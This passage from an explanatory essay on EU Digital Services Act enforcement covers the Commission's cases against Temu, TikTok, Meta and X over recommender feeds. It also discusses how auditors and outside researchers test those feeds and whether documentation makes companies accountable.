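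The Commission needed to show only that Temu could have found out about the chargers, since a few test purchases had been enough to do so. It did not have to show that Temu knew about any particular charger. Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems.

On 26 October the Commission accepted Temu's plan to correct the breach. Temu promised to assess the risks of its own service, use "reliable metrics" to measure whether its countermeasures work, and examine whether its recommender promotes illegal goods, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). Temu has four months to produce an interim assessment.

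The fine was for a bad assessment, not for the sale of the toys, and none of it goes to the people who bought them. The European Commission then addressed the sales more directly. In *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act*, published on 17 November, it said that Temu's product checks and penalties for sellers were ineffective and its moderation weak. Temu may still answer this preliminary accusation and could show that its newer measures work.

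In June 2025, the Commission settled part of its case against AliExpress, another Chinese-owned marketplace, by accepting binding commitments from the company, including on the transparency of its recommender. It also preliminarily found that AliExpress had not properly assessed and reduced the risk of illegal products.

### TikTok, Meta and the design of a feed

The European Commission made its most direct challenge to a recommender on 6 November 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* accuses TikTok of leading users into "rabbit holes", where someone who watches videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more of them. The repetition can harm vulnerable adults and children.

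TikTok offers a "not interested" button, but the Commission says that the algorithm gives viewing time more weight than the user's express choice, as Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* explains. A teenager who watches a dieting video to the end and then rejects it has sent two signals, and the company's settings determine which one wins. The Commission suggests several changes:

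- relying more on what users say they want;
- no longer using viewing time as a signal;
- making the controls easier to find and use;
- testing the algorithm regularly.

These suggestions go beyond moderation. A senior official admits in Gulf News' *EU warns TikTok to revamp 'For You' feed over harmful algorithm risks* that the target is TikTok's business model, which depends on engagement. Another told POLITICO that the Commission had never directly addressed recommenders of this kind. TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said that it gives users "direct and intuitive control", according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*.

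There is a reasonable case against removing viewing time altogether, because most people rarely press a button to rate a video. Without that signal, a feed would be based on much less information about them and might bore them. A company could instead let an express rejection override viewing time, which would address the Commission's example while losing less information. The harm also needs proof. Munger's point about supply applies here too, because a teenager can search for dieting videos. Commission officials said they had concentrated on mental health because the evidence was strongest there. TikTok can now examine and challenge that evidence.

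In earlier preliminary findings, published on 6 February 2026, the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and "highly personalised" recommender (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*). TikTok called this account of its platform "categorically false and entirely meritless", according to Computer Weekly's *European Commission*.

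In July the Commission made similar accusations against Facebook and Instagram (Duffy, 2026, *Facebook and Instagram’s ‘addictive design’ may violate European law, EU Commission finds*). It said that Meta had disregarded information about how long teenagers use its apps at night. If so, Meta's failure differed from Temu's, because Meta already had the information. Meta replied that the findings overlook its accounts for teenagers, which let parents block Instagram at night and limit use to 15 minutes a day. The Commission thinks these tools demand too much time and technical skill from parents.

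In these replies, no company blames an algorithm it cannot control. Temu says it has improved its systems, Meta points to settings it added, and TikTok says users can steer their feeds. The companies have an interest in appearing competent, so their statements don't prove they control every effect. But a company that could not change its feed would have had a strong reason to tell the Commission.

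The Commission has been slow. dpa-AFX's *TikTok gefährdet mentale Gesundheit* ("TikTok endangers mental health") reported that it opened its first case against TikTok in February 2024 and had not fined the company by November 2026. Critics call the Commission hesitant, and it replies that its decisions have to hold up in court. Some cases end without a fine, such as one about advertising transparency that TikTok closed by making binding commitments in December 2025, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breaches*. In January 2026 the Commission widened its investigation of X to cover the risks of X's recommender, including the move to a system based on Grok. X had presumably received no finding about its recommender by November, since officials described that month's finding against TikTok as the first of its kind.

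### What the auditors checked

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares how auditors checked the same rules on different platforms. It covers four reports from the first round of audits under Article 37, three by the accounting firm EY on YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and one by KPMG on TikTok.

Both firms followed an international standard whose methods come from financial auditing. Auditors inspect documents, watch staff carry out a procedure, interview managers, seek confirmation from third parties and repeat some procedures themselves. These methods suit a company's payment approvals, because a rule that works today will normally work tomorrow unless someone changes it, but a recommender may behave differently next week because it has learned from new data.

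Where a platform has options for how its recommender works, the Act also requires it to let users change them. EY compared YouTube's recommendations before and after changing the options and concluded that the options had an effect, but its public report did not give the size of the effect. EY also confirmed that users could easily find and select the options on Facebook and Instagram. KPMG said it could not tell whether TikTok's options had worked throughout the year, because it did not have enough evidence about all the changes to the recommenders.

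A second rule forbids advertisements based on profiling if a platform knows "with reasonable certainty" that the user is a child. In its audit of Meta, EY took this to mean the age the user had given. Many children lie about their age, so a platform can pass an audit on that basis while still showing many of them such advertisements. EY said that YouTube distinguished adults from children with "reasonable accuracy", but the public report gave no error rate.

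Solarova and colleagues observed that TikTok got negative conclusions where KPMG admitted the limits of its checks, while the other platforms got positive ones despite similar difficulties. If that pattern continued, companies would benefit from hiring auditors who admitted fewer limits. The sample is small, though, and KPMG audited only one of the four platforms. TikTok may also have deserved its result because it kept worse records of its changes. The researchers saw only the public versions of the audit reports, and the confidential annexes may contain some of the missing figures.

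### Testing a feed from outside

Researchers can test a recommender without the company's help or access to its code by setting up accounts and controlling what they do. Solarova and colleagues cite a study of the short explanations that TikTok attached to its recommendations. Some accounts in the study had never posted a comment, yet TikTok told them "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos they received. An auditor who relied on such explanations to check whether TikTok was being open with its users would have been misled.

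The auditors did not establish whether a feed without profiling really ignores a user's history, but the same method could check this. Suppose a researcher runs two accounts that have behaved identically, to measure how much feeds differ by chance, and 60 of the first 100 videos are the same. The researcher then trains one account on football and another on dieting, and switches both to the feed without profiling. If these two also share about 60 videos, their histories seem to make no difference. If they share only 20, the platform is probably still using those histories.

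Test accounts don't behave quite like people, and small choices, such as session length, can change the result. Some researchers therefore ask volunteers to donate their own data, such as a record of everything they watched. Donated data show what real people saw, but volunteers may be unusual, and a researcher can't vary one habit while holding the others constant. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues avoided both problems by assigning real users to feeds at random.

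A platform can also change before anyone acts on the results. TikTok's explanations had disappeared by the time Solarova and colleagues wrote their paper. Some tests cover more than ranking. Duffy reported that researchers at New York University and Northeastern University found that 66 per cent of Instagram's safety tools for young people either did not work or were too hard to find. Meta replied that one of the features they criticised, a reminder that teenagers can dismiss, was working as intended.

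Article 40 should make such research easier, but companies have resisted. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok restricted access to public data heavily enough to prevent meaningful research, according to The Tech Portal's *EU finds Meta and TikTok breached data access and user rights’ rules* (2025). Two months later the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the Act's transparency rules, partly through its treatment of researchers.

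### Documenting a decision and answering for it

The main criticism of this approach, which predates the Act, is that people can see inside a system and still be unable to govern it. Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argued this in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018). Disclosure achieves little if those who receive it have no power to act. A company can also publish so much that readers miss what matters, and people who see the system at one moment learn little about how it changes.

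The point about power applies more to users than to the Commission. A user who reads TikTok's ranking parameters and dislikes them can switch feeds or leave, but can't make TikTok justify the parameters. The Commission can demand reasons and then order a change. The point about time applies to everyone, as KPMG's difficulty with a year of changes shows.

Heilbrunn's related worry was that a firm can document every step of a decision and still have nobody who answers for it. The Meta audit shows how this could happen. Meta had a rule for identifying children, EY recorded the rule, and the report reached a positive conclusion, but nobody at Meta had to justify trusting what a child says about her age during that process. Tools such as FunnelAudit would add detail to the record but would not supply that justification.

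Defenders of record-keeping can reply that documents let someone demand the justification later. Jurors in K.G.M.'s case could judge Zuckerberg's targets partly because they had his old emails. The Act requires companies to keep the documents behind each risk assessment for at least three years and give them to regulators on request. In January 2025 the Commission ordered X to preserve internal documents about changes to its recommender for the rest of that year. Article 54 lets users seek compensation for losses caused by a breach. A company that wrote down a risk and then ignored it would struggle to convince a court that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

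The reply is sound, but such a claim would still be difficult. The duty to hand over documents is owed to regulators, so an injured user would have to rely on national rules of evidence, which in many EU countries give claimants less evidence than American courts do. She would also have to prove that the breach caused her loss. The three-year minimum for keeping documents is also short. The evidence about Project Nessie will be much older than that if it reaches a judge, and a company that kept its files only for the required period could have destroyed the relevant ones by then.

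Companies also know their own words can be used against them, which gives them a reason to write vague assessments. The Temu decision makes vagueness riskier, because the Commission criticized Temu's assessment partly for not being specific enough.
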